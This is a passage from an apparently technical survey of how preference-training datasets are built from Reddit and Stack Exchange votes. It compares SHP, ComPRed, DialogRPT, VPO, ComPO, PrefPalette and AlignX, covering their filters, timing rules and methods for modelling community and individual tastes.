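| Communities | 18 large subreddits where people want helpful answers | 187 subreddits in five themes, chosen because their preferences may differ |
| Type of post | Text posts only | Posts that a model classes as questions |
| Language | English data, no filter listed | English, checked with a language classifier |
| Adult content | Excluded | Excluded |
| Minimum score | 10 for the post, 2 for each reply | None listed |
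| Authors excluded | Deleted users, moderators and, for replies, the original poster | Original poster, for replies |
| Edited text | Edited posts excluded | Edited replies excluded |
| Other text excluded | Link posts | Deleted replies, pinned posts and comments, and any text with images, video, web addresses, usernames or the word "Reddit" |
| Difference in length | No limit | At most five times as many sentences |
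| Ratio of scores | Any higher score counts; at least 2 suggested for training | At least 2 |
| Limit per thread | 50 replies; a limit on pairs suggested for training | 5 pairs |
| Size | 385,563 pairs | 1,371,271 training pairs |

The choice of communities determines much of what a model can learn about taste. To get replies with some basis in fact, SHP favors subreddits like r/askscience over ones where people mainly share personal experiences. For ComPRed, Kumar and colleagues looked for communities that discuss similar subjects but value different answers. Slightly more than half of ComPRed's training pairs come from its 37 subreddits about gender and sexuality, and only about 2% from its five history subreddits. *SHP-2*, Stanford NLP's successor to SHP, adds threads from Stack Exchange and has between one and ten million examples.

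Filters on posts make sure that the prompt can stand alone. If a post consists of a link, the replies may discuss a page that isn't in the prompt. If the author edited the post, some replies may answer an earlier version. A post that announces a harvest is likely to attract congratulations, which are poor training for answering requests, so ComPRed includes only questions. SHP relies on its choice of subreddits to exclude such posts, though it also includes r/ChangeMyView, where people post opinions. SHP expands the abbreviation "CMV" to "Change my view that", which makes those posts read more like requests. The minimum post score of 10 removes threads that too few people saw for the votes to be informative.

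ComPRed applies its language and adult-content filters to both posts and replies to keep out text that an English-language assistant should not imitate. The adult-content filter relies on a label attached to the thread, so it can miss explicit text in unlabelled threads. SHP's builders warn that their data may also contain discriminatory language, even though they chose well-moderated subreddits.

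Replies by the original poster are often thanks or further details about the problem. Moderators' comments tend to be reminders of the rules, and a pinned comment stays at the top of the page regardless of its quality. A deleted reply may have no text left to learn from, and the votes on an edited reply may be for an earlier version. Removing edited replies also discards those from careful people who came back to correct a mistake.

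Replies that mention usernames or Reddit itself would make little sense coming from a chatbot. The ban on web addresses removes replies that rely on a page the model cannot open, but it conflicts with one of ComPRed's aims. Kumar and colleagues included both r/AskHistorians and r/History because answers on the former are expected to be detailed and give sources. The ban removes any answer that links to its sources, although answers that cite books by name can stay.

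Each reply must have a score of at least 2, which means at least one more upvote than downvotes. This minimum removes replies that readers rejected or ignored, including many that are off topic or abusive. It also keeps score ratios meaningful, since dividing a score of 87 by zero or a negative number would not show how much more readers liked the higher-scoring reply.

Both datasets then keep a pair only if the preferred reply was posted later, because earlier replies have more time to collect votes. In the gardening thread, this leaves B over A and B over C.

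ComPRed applies its length limit to pairs because a reply is only long or short compared with another. It drops a pair if one reply has twelve sentences and the other has two, since the votes may reflect effort or length more than anything else in the text. It keeps a pair with ten sentences against two, so a model can still learn to favour longer replies. The filter also removes some evidence about people who prefer a single sentence to a long explanation.

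Finally, the score ratio removes pairs that were nearly tied. Reply B's 87 is 2.1 times reply A's 41, so the pair stays in ComPRed, but it would drop out if A had three more points. The ratio is a crude test of how certain the label is. Scores of 400 and 210 fail it, despite a gap of 190, while scores of 4 and 2 pass. Suppose two equally good replies each start with a score of 1, and four readers each upvote one of them at random. Half of the time, the scores will end at 4 and 2, which satisfies both the twofold ratio and SHP's minimum score by chance.

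### Limiting the pairs from each thread

Without a limit, a few popular threads can dominate a dataset. A thread with 50 replies can produce 1,225 pairs, and if each pair has equal weight in training, that thread counts as much as 408 threads the size of the gardening one. Each reply appears in 49 pairs, so a model can learn to recognize particular replies instead of what makes one reply better than another. The rule on reply times reduces these numbers but does not remove the imbalance.

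SHP's limit of 50 replies prevents only the most extreme cases of one post supplying many pairs. Its 62,888 pairs from r/AskEngineers come from at most 7,500 posts, an average of more than eight pairs per post. A limit of five pairs per post would leave at most 37,500. ComPRed keeps at most five randomly chosen pairs per thread, so its training pairs must come from at least 274,000 threads.

The limit of five pairs per thread has to come after the other filters. If a builder chose five pairs first and then applied the score ratio, many threads would be left with fewer than five pairs even though others qualified. The limit also reduces variety, since five pairs can include at most ten replies, and a thread with 50 replies loses at least 40 of them.

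Each thread must also go entirely into either the training data or the test data. Otherwise the same reply could appear in both. SHP is split by post, and Kumar and colleagues set aside 2.5% of threads before making any training pairs.

### Filtering for quality without losing taste

The pair of B over C mostly teaches a model that advice is better than a joke. Nearly everyone who asks about seedlings would agree, so the pair reflects quality much more than taste. A and B both give sound advice, A in nine words and B with a reason and an extra tip, so the choice between them depends more on the reader. A builder interested in taste would want to remove replies like C and keep pairs like A and B. Scores are a poor way to decide which replies to remove, because a low score can mean that a reply is bad or that it suits only a minority.

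A minimum score does not distinguish replies that divided voters from replies that few people voted on. A reply with 30 upvotes and 30 downvotes has a score of 1 and fails SHP's minimum of 2, while a reply with one upvote and no downvotes has a score of 2 and passes. SHP records the share of votes that were upvotes for each post but only the net score for each reply, so its data cannot identify divisive replies.

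The twofold ratio removes disagreement more directly. Take the 100 people of whom 60 preferred a short answer and 40 a long one, and suppose each upvotes the answer they prefer. The scores are 61 and 41, a ratio of about 1.5, so the pair is dropped and the dataset doesn't record the preference of the 40 people who wanted the long answer, even as the losing side. When there are many votes, a ratio of at least 2 means that the winner received at least two thirds of them, so the remaining pairs come from cases where a large majority agreed.

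This filter can preserve differences between communities. Two subreddits with opposite tastes can both produce clear ratios if most members within each subreddit agree. This suits Kumar and colleagues' aim of learning what communities prefer.

Some evidence suggests that strict filtering improves a model's predictions of votes. SHP's creators trained a model with about three billion parameters on pairs from r/AskCulinary, once with the full set and once with only the pairs whose score ratio was at least 2, using at most five per post. The smaller set gave higher accuracy on test pairs with ratios below 3.5 and was not meaningfully worse above that. Accuracy improved even on pairs with ratios below 2, which the smaller set excluded, presumably because chance has so much influence on the labels of close pairs.

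The experiment covered only one subreddit. It also changed both the limit on pairs and the score ratio, so the gain may have come from either change or both. Accuracy was measured as agreement with the higher score, and a model could do well on this measure while ignoring every minority taste. The result therefore supports strict filtering for learning a community's preference, but not for learning individual preferences.

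A dataset builder who wants to keep unpopular tastes has to judge quality without votes. Li and colleagues choose pairs by trait labels, so a reply can be the preferred one whatever its score. A builder could also use a language model to discard replies that fail to answer the post, then keep the rest even when their scores are close. But the model's judgments may also follow majority taste. In Li and colleagues' example of the parent asking for advice about a daughter, GPT-4o favours the encouraging reply over the harsh one that the sarcastic user is supposed to prefer. If GPT-4o also filtered the replies, it might discard the harsh one before it could be paired with another.

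## Making pairs from votes and training for a community's preferences

A reply's score depends on how many people saw it as well as how much they liked it. Suppose 100 people an hour read a thread for six hours. One reply appears at the start, and 10% of its readers upvote it. A better reply appears three hours later, and 15% of its readers upvote it. The first reply ends with 60 upvotes and the better one with 45, so a pair labelled by raw votes would teach a model to prefer the worse reply.

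Real threads can be more lopsided than this, because a reply that collects votes early may also sit higher on the page. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found in *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data* that early replies on Reddit attract more votes and more answers than later replies to the same message. Anyone who makes pairs from votes has to decide how to handle this head start.

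### DialogRPT and Anthropic's pairs

Gao and colleagues at Microsoft paired two replies only if they had appeared within an hour of each other. Either reply could win, but it had to lead by a set margin, and a reply with more downvotes than upvotes could only be the loser. They made 133 million pairs from Reddit threads of 2011 and 2012 and used them to train DialogRPT, a group of models that rank possible replies in a conversation. The one-hour limit reduces the earlier reply's head start but doesn't remove it, since fifty extra minutes near the beginning of a busy thread may bring a lot of votes.

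Only 40.7 million of the 133 million pairs compare votes. Another 47.4 million compare how many answers a reply drew or how long the conversation continued after it. Drawing answers is different from being liked, and the two correlated only weakly, at about 0.33 to 0.35. The remaining pairs train a model to tell a genuine reply from a random or machine-written one.

The model trained on votes picked the higher-scoring reply in 68.3% of test pairs, compared with 53.1% for choosing by length alone. Gao and colleagues also asked annotators which of two machine-written replies they would rather send or receive. The models trained on votes and answers predicted those choices 62.9% of the time, and adding the model that recognizes human replies raised this to 79.2%. The annotators apparently cared a good deal about whether a reply sounded human, and votes on human replies provide little information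 about that.

A year later, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2021) trained reward models on public data, including forum pairs, and then on smaller sets of specific preferences. They hoped the first stage would reduce the number of expensive comparisons they needed. They took 1.1 million training pairs from Reddit and 5.8 million from Stack Exchange. For Reddit, they labelled the comment with more upvotes as the better one and did not adjust for posting time. Their main safeguard was a list of subreddits they considered high-quality, including r/gardening.

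For Stack Exchange they calculated a score from an answer's upvotes, $u$, and whether the asker had accepted it:

$$s = \text{round}\big(\log_2(1+u)\big) + \begin{cases}1 & \text{if accepted}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Answers with a negative vote total got a score of −1. Each pair consisted of two sampled answers with different scores. With this formula, an answer with 87 upvotes scores 6 and one with 41 scores 5, so the first is preferred. If the asker accepted the second answer, both would score 6 and could not form a pair. Acceptance therefore counts for about as much as doubling the upvotes. The label mixes the community's preference with one person's choice, and someone looking at a finished pair cannot tell which of the two decided it.

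The warm-up helped, but it helped more when Askell and colleagues discarded part of the ranking. They turned each pair into two simpler exercises, in which the model learned to attach the word "good" to the better text and "bad" to the worse one. After further training on 500 pairs from the final task, models warmed up this way were about 5 percentage points more accurate than models warmed up on the original ranking. After 5,000 pairs, the difference was about 2 points. Askell and colleagues suggest that a model may have to unlearn a detailed ranking from one source when the next task ranks things differently.

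Training on comparisons alone also transferred poorly and usually did worse than skipping the warm-up. The warm-up worked once the model was also trained to write out the better text. Askell and colleagues suspected that comparisons by themselves teach trivial features such as length.

### SHP's time rule

In 2023, SHP used a stricter rule to address the timing problem, keeping a pair only if the preferred reply was posted later. Let $n$ be the number of people who see a reply and $q$ the share of them who upvote it, so it gets roughly $nq$ votes. If the later reply got more votes than the earlier one without having more viewers, its $q$ must be higher. In the example of the two replies three hours apart, the rule drops the misleading pair. If the better reply had appeared after one hour, it would have collected 75 upvotes against 60, and the rule would have kept the pair with the right label.

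The Hugging Face page for SHP states this rule correctly in its introduction but reverses it in its list of selection criteria, where the preferred comment A is "written no later than B". The data field definitions confirm the introduction's version, since the number of seconds by which the preferred comment followed the other is never negative.

For example, a thread might have four replies, posted 0, 10, 60 and 180 minutes after the post, with scores of 40, 12, 90 and 20. They form six possible pairs. The last column is based on DialogRPT's one-hour limit and the assumption that each score difference is large enough to count.

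| Posting times (minutes) | Scores | SHP's time rule | Twofold score ratio as well | DialogRPT's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 10 | 40 and 12 | Drops | – | Keeps, earlier reply preferred |
| 0 and 60 | 40 and 90 | Keeps | Keeps (2.25) | Keeps, later reply preferred |
| 0 and 180 | 40 and 20 | Drops | – | Drops |
| 10 and 60 | 12 and 90 | Keeps | Keeps (7.5) | Keeps, later reply preferred |
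| 10 and 180 | 12 and 20 | Keeps | Drops (1.67) | Drops |
| 60 and 180 | 90 and 20 | Drops | – | Drops |

Three pairs pass the time rule, and two of them also pass the twofold ratio. A programmer who followed the sentence that states the time rule backwards would instead keep the other three, in which the winning reply may have more votes because it was posted earlier.

The rule assumes that the later reply had no larger audience than the earlier one. This is usually reasonable, but if, for example, a thread becomes popular after three hours and the site shows a new reply at the top, that reply may reach more people than an older one further down. Visible scores may also sway voters.

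A model with about three billion parameters, trained on all 18 SHP subreddits, picks the higher-scoring reply in 72% to 73% of test pairs. According to the Hugging Face page, accuracy ranges from 65% to 80% between subreddits. SHP's creators also released two models trained on SHP together with another preference dataset, and the larger one, with roughly four times as many parameters, was only 0.8 points more accurate. Some of the remaining errors are probably due to noise in the votes, which a larger model cannot predict. According to the same page, a model trained on one subreddit does poorly on an unrelated one, for example when it is trained on cooking and tested on cars. That could reflect different tastes or just different subject matter.

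### The later reply always wins

Because of the time rule, the preferred reply is always the later one, in both the training and test data. A model that could recognize late replies would therefore get every test pair right without judging quality. SHP shuffles the two replies in each pair, so their order doesn't reveal which one was posted later, but their wording might.

People who reply late can read the earlier replies. They may open with "as others have said", correct a mistake, or combine several suggestions into one answer. They may also have spent longer writing. Many of these habits make a reply better, so it is partly justified to prefer them. But a chatbot answering a new question has no earlier replies to correct, and its users gain nothing if it writes as though there were some.

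The rule also prevents the first reply in a thread from being preferred and the last from being rejected. In the gardening thread, the short but sound reply A therefore appears only as the rejected reply in a pair with B, even though it easily outscored C. A model trained on many such pairs could learn that quick, short answers are bad.

Some evidence on length comes from r/WritingPrompts, where people post story ideas and others reply with stories. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) made pairs from stories with at least 10 upvotes, applied the time rule, and required the winner to lead by at least 25% of its own votes. In the four-reply thread, this would keep all three pairs that pass the time rule, because the lead of 20 votes over 12 is 40% of the winner's votes.

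After these steps, the winner was the longer story in 65.25% of pairs. This could be because readers like long stories, or because long stories take longer to write and so are posted later. Length predicted the winner much less well in DialogRPT's data, where either reply could win, but ordinary Reddit comments differ from short stories in so many ways that this is only weak evidence for the second explanation. Fein and colleagues then removed pairs until the winner was as likely to be the shorter story as the longer one, for every size of length difference. This left 43,827 training pairs and 2,480 test pairs.

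LitBench tested these choices by training the same one-billion-parameter reward model on different versions of the data. Without the time rule, accuracy on its test pairs levelled off at about 65%. With the time rule but without balancing length, accuracy reached about 70%, and the model strongly preferred longer stories. Both versions were many times larger than the fully filtered data, but the models trained on them levelled off at lower accuracy.

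This is the best direct evidence for the time rule, but the test pairs follow the rule too. A model trained on pairs in which the later story always wins may do better on the test because its labels are cleaner, or because it has learned signs of lateness that also predict the winner in the test pairs. A fairer test would include pairs that don't depend on the rule, such as stories posted within a minute or two of each other.

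Fein and colleagues ran one test that avoids the problem, because its stories had no posting times. They had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then used their reward model to select the best and worst for each prompt. Forty-six readers recruited online chose the story the model rated best 57% of the time and the one it rated worst 41% of the time. So the model had learned something that carries over to readers outside Reddit, though the margin is modest for a comparison between the best and worst of 64 stories.

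On pairs of Reddit stories, the study's best reward models matched the votes 78% of the time. The best general-purpose model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, matched them 73% of the time without special training. Asking a trained model to reason before choosing lowered its accuracy to 72%.

Researchers now use r/WritingPrompts votes for several purposes. *EnGRICH* (2026), which trains models to judge text with the help of human critiques, uses LitBench's pairs for both training and testing. *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the creativity of models by using a trained reward model to predict which of two stories would get more upvotes on Reddit. Upvotes reflect a rather particular idea of creativity. When Fein and colleagues read 50 of their pairs, they noticed that the winners often had a twist or a clever punchline.

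*Right in the Right Way* (2026) ranks Reddit stories by score and keeps 25,000 high-scoring ones as examples for a model to imitate, instead of forming pairs. Ranking by score brings back the original problem of favouring stories that appeared early.

### Using the size of the vote gap

Requiring a twofold ratio between vote counts removes pairs with close results. *VPO* (Cho, Park and Lee, 2024) keeps those pairs and trains the model with information about how decisive each result was.

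Their example from SHP is a post by someone who halves the sugar in a cheesecake and wonders why recipes call for so much. The top reply, which explains how sugar balances the rich ingredients, has 101 votes. The others have 15, 14 and 9. Standard DPO learns that 15 beats 14 as firmly as 101 beats 9. VPO replaces that certainty with an estimated probability that the first reply is better:

$$p = \frac{v_1 + c}{v_1 + v_2 + 2c}$$

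Here $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the votes for the two replies. The number $c$ acts like $c$ imaginary votes for each reply, so a handful of real votes cannot produce near-certainty. With $c = 1$, votes of 101 to 9 give 0.91, 15 to 14 give 0.52, and 14 to 9 give 0.60.

The new loss counts both possible outcomes, weighted by this probability. If $g$ is the gap in reward between the two replies, the loss for a pair is:

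$$-\,p\,\log\sigma(g) \;-\; (1-p)\,\log\sigma(-g)$$

The loss is lowest when $\sigma(g) = p$, or $g = \ln\frac{v_1 + c}{v_2 + c}$. For 87 votes against 41, the target gap is about 0.74. For 42 against 41, it is 0.02, which leaves the two replies nearly level. By contrast, standard DPO can always lower its loss on any single pair by widening the gap, which is one reason it can become unstable when training goes on too long.

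Cho and colleagues trained models on SHP and had an automatic judge compare their answers with those of the same models before preference training. A score of 50% means no improvement.

| Model and method | SHP prompts | SHP prompts, adjusted for length | General instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B, DPO | 52.9% | 51.8% | 55.9% |
| Pythia 2.8B, DPO with vote margins | 53.4% | 52.1% | 57.1% |
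| LLaMA 7B, DPO | 42.1% | 28.0% | 32.7% |
| LLaMA 7B, DPO with vote margins | 51.8% | 41.4% | 55.4% |

For Pythia, the gains are within the margin of error. For LLaMA, standard DPO made the answers worse, and using the vote margins reversed most of the decline. However, a simpler method that softens every label by the same amount also brought LLaMA back to 48.4% on SHP prompts and 52.1% on general instructions. Much of the benefit may therefore come from making the labels less certain overall, and a smaller part from using the vote margins to decide which labels to soften.

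The formula treats the two vote totals as a single poll in which each voter chose one reply, but Reddit readers can upvote both, and Reddit subtracts downvotes from its scores. In SHP, the winning reply also had less time to collect votes, so the margin probably understates how much readers preferred it. The margin still gives more information about a community's preferences than a label showing only which reply won.

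### ComPO puts the subreddit's name in the prompt

All of these methods can mix votes from different communities as if they came from a single group. In ComPO, short for community preference optimization, Kumar and colleagues identify the community by putting the name of the subreddit, such as r/conservative, in front of the post. They first trained a model to imitate preferred replies, then applied DPO, including the name in both steps. The model learns $\pi(y \mid x, r)$, the probability of a reply $y$ given a post $x$ and a subreddit $r$.

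Nothing else in the method has to change. The term that cancels in DPO now depends on the subreddit as well as the post, but it still cancels because the replies in a pair share both. Kumar and colleagues use each subreddit's name instead of inventing a symbol for it, since earlier work had found that ordinary words do just as well. A name also lets the model use what it has already learned about the subreddit.

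They first checked whether the subreddit's name helped a reward model predict votes. They then trained a separate Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters for each of ComPRed's five subjects. The table shows the results of the check, followed by how often ComPO beat ordinary DPO trained without names. The last column shows how often ComPO's answers with a random subreddit's name beat its answers with the right name.

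| Subject | Reward accuracy without name | Reward accuracy with name | ComPO's wins against DPO | Wins with a random name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 65.7% | 66.0% | 56.7% | 47.8% |
| Science | 66.1% | 66.2% | 55.6% | 44.2% |
| History | 64.1% | 65.2% | 62.3% | 43.8% |
| Politics | 63.4% | 64.2% | 59.7% | 41.2% |
| Gender and sexuality | 63.3% | 64.5% | 55.0% | 46.1% |

When ComPO was given random community names, its answers got worse in every subject, and most of all in politics, where a model writing for the wrong side would be expected to do badly. This is the most convincing evidence that ComPO learned what particular communities prefer, because the wrong name should have done little harm if training had only improved its writing in general.

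The wins against DPO are harder to interpret. GPT-4 decided them by guessing which answer would get more upvotes in the subreddit. ComPO did not win most in the subjects where the subreddit's name most improved the prediction of votes. Gender and sexuality has the largest gain in reward accuracy but the smallest share of wins. ComPO's advantage also nearly disappears when both methods are compared with the same opponent. In politics, DPO won 58.2% of comparisons against a model trained only to imitate replies, without names, and ComPO won 59.9%. When the imitating model had names too, the figures were 61.4% and 62.0%. One would expect a larger gap from a method that beats DPO 60% of the time.

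Human annotators also gave ComPO an edge. Kumar and colleagues recruited people who resembled the members of eight subreddits. For r/AskWomen, for example, they recruited women who used Reddit. About 58% of the annotators were at least occasional users of the subreddit they judged, and the others spent five to ten minutes browsing it. Three annotators judged each of 239 questions, picking the answer they thought would get more upvotes. They chose ComPO's answer 46.5% of the time and DPO's 37.1%, and called the rest ties. ComPO's lead was widest on r/Conservative, at 50.6% to 27.6%. Results were mixed on the history subreddits, where GPT-4 had favoured ComPO most strongly.

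Part of this lead may have little to do with taste. About 18.8% of DPO's answers were marked as gibberish by at least one annotator, compared with 14.2% of ComPO's, and readable answers tend to beat unreadable ones in any community. The annotators also agreed with each other only moderately. They were predicting a crowd's votes, so even a perfect result would show what the community prefers rather than what the annotators themselves liked.

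### PrefPalette and the reasons behind votes

ComPO can adapt to a subreddit without revealing what the subreddit likes. In *PrefPalette*, Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025) tried to make those preferences visible. They chose 19 attributes that might influence votes. Nine describe style, including formality, sarcasm and empathy. The other ten, including tradition, security and achievement, come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values.

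The first step is to teach small models to recognize each attribute. A large model, Llama 3 405B, rewrote Reddit comments at five levels of an attribute. The versions of a comment were meant to keep the same meaning but might range from hostile to warmly supportive. A one-billion-parameter model then learned to identify which of two versions had more of the attribute. Rewriting helps separate attributes that often occur together in real comments, such as supportiveness and politeness.

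In the second step, a preference model reads a post and a reply and combines its own reading with those of the 19 attribute models:

$$h = h_{\text{text}} + \gamma \sum_{i=1}^{19} \alpha_i h_i$$

Each $h$ is a list of numbers representing what a model has extracted from the text. The weights $\alpha_i$ add up to one and depend on the post and reply, and $\gamma$ sets how much the attributes count overall. The model learns all of these from pairs labelled by votes. Training leaves out the attribute readings more and more often, so the finished model can work without them. Averaging the weights over a subreddit's threads gives a profile of the community. Verbosity and stimulation had the highest average weights for r/AskHistorians, as did sarcasm and directness for r/MaliciousCompliance, where people tell stories about following orders to the letter.

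PrefPalette predicted votes correctly for 84.9% of pairs, averaged over 45 subreddits, compared with 57.9% for GPT-4o. The difference is 27 percentage points, which the paper reports as a relative improvement of 46.6%. Most of this gain comes from training on Reddit votes. A version of DialogRPT retrained on the same data reached 80.9%, and ValueScope, an earlier method that also gives the model information about posting time, reached 83.7%. PrefPalette without its 19 attributes also scored 83.7%, so the attributes added 1.2 points.

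The model was trained on threads from 2022, and its accuracy fell to 69.3% on threads from January 2023. The retrained DialogRPT fell to 56.2%. Communities' tastes are unlikely to change that much in a few weeks, so the models had probably learned a lot about the topics and jokes of 2022. ValueScope held up much better than DialogRPT, at 68.0%, which suggests that knowing when a reply appeared helps to predict its votes. Li, Sclar and colleagues labelled pairs by which comment had more votes and describe no correction for the extra time earlier comments had to collect them, so their model may partly be predicting a comment's exposure.

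The community profiles are plausible guesses about what a community values. A weight shows how much the model uses an attribute, but not whether the community likes it, so sarcasm could have a high weight both in a community that rewards it and in one that punishes it. Human checks found only weak correlations. On r/AskHistorians, the correlation between length and votes was 0.12, so length accounts for less than 2% of the variation in votes. The correlation for stimulation, based on 100 pairs rated by annotators, was 0.10, which is too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of that size.

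GPT-4o's poor result also matters for ComPO, because Kumar and colleagues used the related model GPT-4 to judge what each subreddit would upvote. In *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness when they asked models to identify a particular subreddit's highly upvoted comments. General-purpose models given simple instructions missed more than 80% of them. GPT-4o tended to reject short, witty or mildly profane comments as low-effort, even where members loved them. A judge like this may reward answers that match assumptions about a subreddit built into the model. Actual votes, or members' own choices, would be better evidence of what members like.

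*Density-Guided Response Optimization* (2026) avoids pairwise labels and vote comparisons. It starts from replies that a community has accepted and left up, and treats a new reply as better when it resembles many of them. This method seems to favour typical replies over unusual good ones. *CommunityBench* (2026), a test of how well models match communities, instead selects for variety. It picks replies of low, middling and high popularity and rejects any that are too similar, so that a model has distinct replies to choose from.

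### When the post already reveals its community

The subreddit's name can improve reward accuracy only when the model can't infer the community from the post itself. A question about string theory, for example, reveals what kind of forum it came from, so the model can learn how people in such forums vote without seeing a name. The small gains from adding the name therefore don't necessarily mean that communities hardly differ.

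In symbols, a model that doesn't know the subreddit has to average over the possibilities:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, r)$$

If a post's wording makes it nearly certain which subreddit it came from, the average is almost the same as that subreddit's own preference. In the earlier example of two groups with opposite tastes, giving the model the group's name raised its accuracy from 50% to 90%. When the wording already makes it 95% certain that a post came from the first group, adding the name raises accuracy only from 86% to 90%.

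Kumar and colleagues tested this explanation by training a classifier to guess the subreddit from the post alone, then checking whether its confidence predicted when ComPO would beat a model without subreddit names. ComPO did win more often on posts whose subreddit was hard to guess, but the effect was small. Their estimate implies that if ComPO wins 56% of the time on posts the classifier assigns to the right subreddit with 90% probability, it wins about 59% of the time on posts where that probability is 1%. How predictable the subreddit is therefore only partly explains why the gains are modest.

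Replies also reveal which community they come from. Goyal and colleagues collected 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits, half from the top 5% by score and half from the bottom 70%. They measured how often a model rates a randomly chosen high-scoring comment above a randomly chosen low-scoring one, where guessing gives 0.50. A fine-tuned model with four billion parameters reached 0.65 from the comment alone. Adding the subreddit's name and description raised this to 0.66, and adding the message the comment answered raised it to 0.71. The researchers suggest that the fine-tuned model had already learned the communities' habits, so the conversation was the main thing it still lacked.

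Training a separate model for each subreddit helped a little more. The strongest type of model's score rose from 0.73 to 0.74, and a simple statistical model's rose from 0.65 to 0.69. DialogRPT, which learned from votes across Reddit, reached only 0.59 without further training. The communities seem to have their own tastes, although these scores mix comments from different threads, and Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that timing and visibility affect them.

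A community's name can help only with pairs where communities disagree and the post does not show which one is being asked. In many other pairs, the replies differ in quality, which most communities judge alike, and in some, chance decided the label. A builder could look for more pairs where the name matters by finding people who asked the same question in two subreddits. The two sets of replies would still differ, but the post would no longer reveal the community.

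## Making pairs that stand for individual tastes

Some gardeners would rather read reply C's joke than reply B's advice, but pairing by votes either makes B the winner or drops the pair.

Ideally, a builder would record one identifiable person's choices across many threads, but few such datasets exist. *EpiPersona* (2026), which models individual people's preferences, describes such data as "exceedingly difficult" to collect. It uses two exceptions, Arena and PRISM, which contain several choices per person between chatbot answers.

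To build their dataset, AlignX, Li and colleagues label one of two replies as preferred and then construct a reader whose tastes match that label. This method uses no recorded choices by Reddit users and can produce a pair for almost any taste, including tastes that lose every vote.

### The examples and their 90 traits

AlignX has 1,311,622 examples, of which 1,225,988, or 93.5%, come from Reddit through ComPRed. The other 85,634 come from three existing datasets for training language models: UltraFeedback (71,826), PKU-SafeRLHF (10,714) and HelpSteer2 (3,094). Li and colleagues added these to cover general standards such as safety, honesty and following instructions. There are 36,169 examples about following instructions but only 26 about coherence.

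Each example contains a post, a preferred reply, a less preferred reply, a persona, and the direction of the preference on each of 90 traits. The direction is positive if the reader wants more of a trait, negative if the reader wants less, and neutral if the reader has no clear preference. The traits come from psychology, earlier work on training language models, and the interest tags of platforms such as Zhihu, X and Facebook.

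| Source | Number of traits | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about a person | 2 | Age group, gender |
| The Big Five model of personality | 5 | Agreeableness, openness |
| Maslow's hierarchy of needs | 16 | Saving habits, concise or detailed style |
| Murray's system of needs | 17 | Need for order, autonomy, play |
| Earlier datasets for training language models | 7 | Concern for honesty, helpfulness, complexity |
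| Interest tags from content platforms | 43 | Science, parenting, humour, weddings |

The list mixes properties of a reply's wording, such as a detailed style, with subjects, such as weddings, and attributes of a person, such as age. Some traits also overlap, such as "science", "knowledge" and "preference for a certain knowledge area". Li and colleagues identified 50 related pairs among the 4,005 possible ones, and kept them because similar traits can still differ in nuance. Because of this overlap, one underlying interest can count several times in the later matching step.

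### Labelling the replies

A language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, reads a post and a reply and answers a multiple-choice question about each trait. For agreeableness, the options are high, low, and "comments alone cannot reflect", meaning the reply gives no evidence either way. For a subject such as painting, the options are likes, dislikes, and the same third option. Each reply needs 90 labels, one per trait, so a thread with six replies needs 540.

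Li and colleagues' instructions to the model include a sample post about a nurse at an urgent care centre who asked whether the writer might be pregnant, though the nurse had just heard about an operation that rules it out. Someone replies with a crude joke. In the sample labels, the commenter has low neuroticism and high extraversion, and an interest in painting is marked as impossible to judge.

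These questions are about the person who wrote the reply, but the labels describe the person who would prefer it. AlignX therefore has the same weakness as the argument from authorship. This is especially clear for neuroticism, since an anxious person may well prefer a calm reply.

### From six replies to one pair

The procedure divides the replies to a post into three groups, so the gardening thread needs a few more replies to illustrate it. In the table, 1 means "low" or "dislikes", 2 means "no evidence", and 3 means "high" or "likes". Li and colleagues number the levels from 1 to 3, and their comparisons make sense only if "no evidence" is in the middle. The labels are invented, and the table uses four traits instead of the full 90.

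| Reply | Text | Agreeable | Detailed | Science | Humour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Too little light. Hang a lamp right above them." | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | "They are stretching for light. Lower the lamp, and when you repot, bury the stem up to the first leaves. It will grow roots." | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| C | "Just buy plants in May like the rest of us." | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| D | "Everyone's first batch does this, don't feel bad! A brighter window will fix it." | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
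| E | "This is etiolation. In dim light the stem cells stretch. Lower the lamp and leave it on for 14 hours." | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| F | "Mine flopped too. I gave them names and a funeral." | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The first step is one-hot encoding, which turns each label into three numbers, with a 1 for the level that applies and a 0 for each of the other two. Level 1 becomes (1, 0, 0), level 2 becomes (0, 1, 0) and level 3 becomes (0, 0, 1). With 90 traits, every reply becomes a list of 270 numbers, 90 of which are ones.

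Next, a standard method called k-means sorts the replies into three clusters. It starts with three central points, assigns each reply to the nearest one, and moves each point to the average of its replies. It repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing. Under one-hot encoding, the squared distance between two replies is twice the number of traits where their levels differ. C and F differ only in agreeableness, so their squared distance is 2. C and B differ on all four traits, so theirs is 8. The best clustering puts A with D, B with E, and C with F, which roughly separates short advice, explanations and jokes.

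This encoding ignores the order of the levels, so a high label is as far from a low label as it is from no evidence. The clusters may therefore partly separate replies that reveal a lot about their authors from replies that reveal little. Long replies probably reveal more, so length could affect the clusters even though no trait measures it directly.

Li and colleagues then pick two of the three clusters at random and one reply from each. Because the replies come from different clusters, their labels can't be identical, but they may differ on only one trait. Suppose they draw C and B, and C is the preferred reply. Comparing the levels of C and B gives the direction on each trait.

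| Trait | Level in C | Level in B | Direction if C wins | Direction if B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | 1 | 3 | Negative | Positive |
| Detailed | 1 | 3 | Negative | Positive |
| Science | 2 | 3 | Negative | Positive |
| Humour | 3 | 2 | Positive | Negative |

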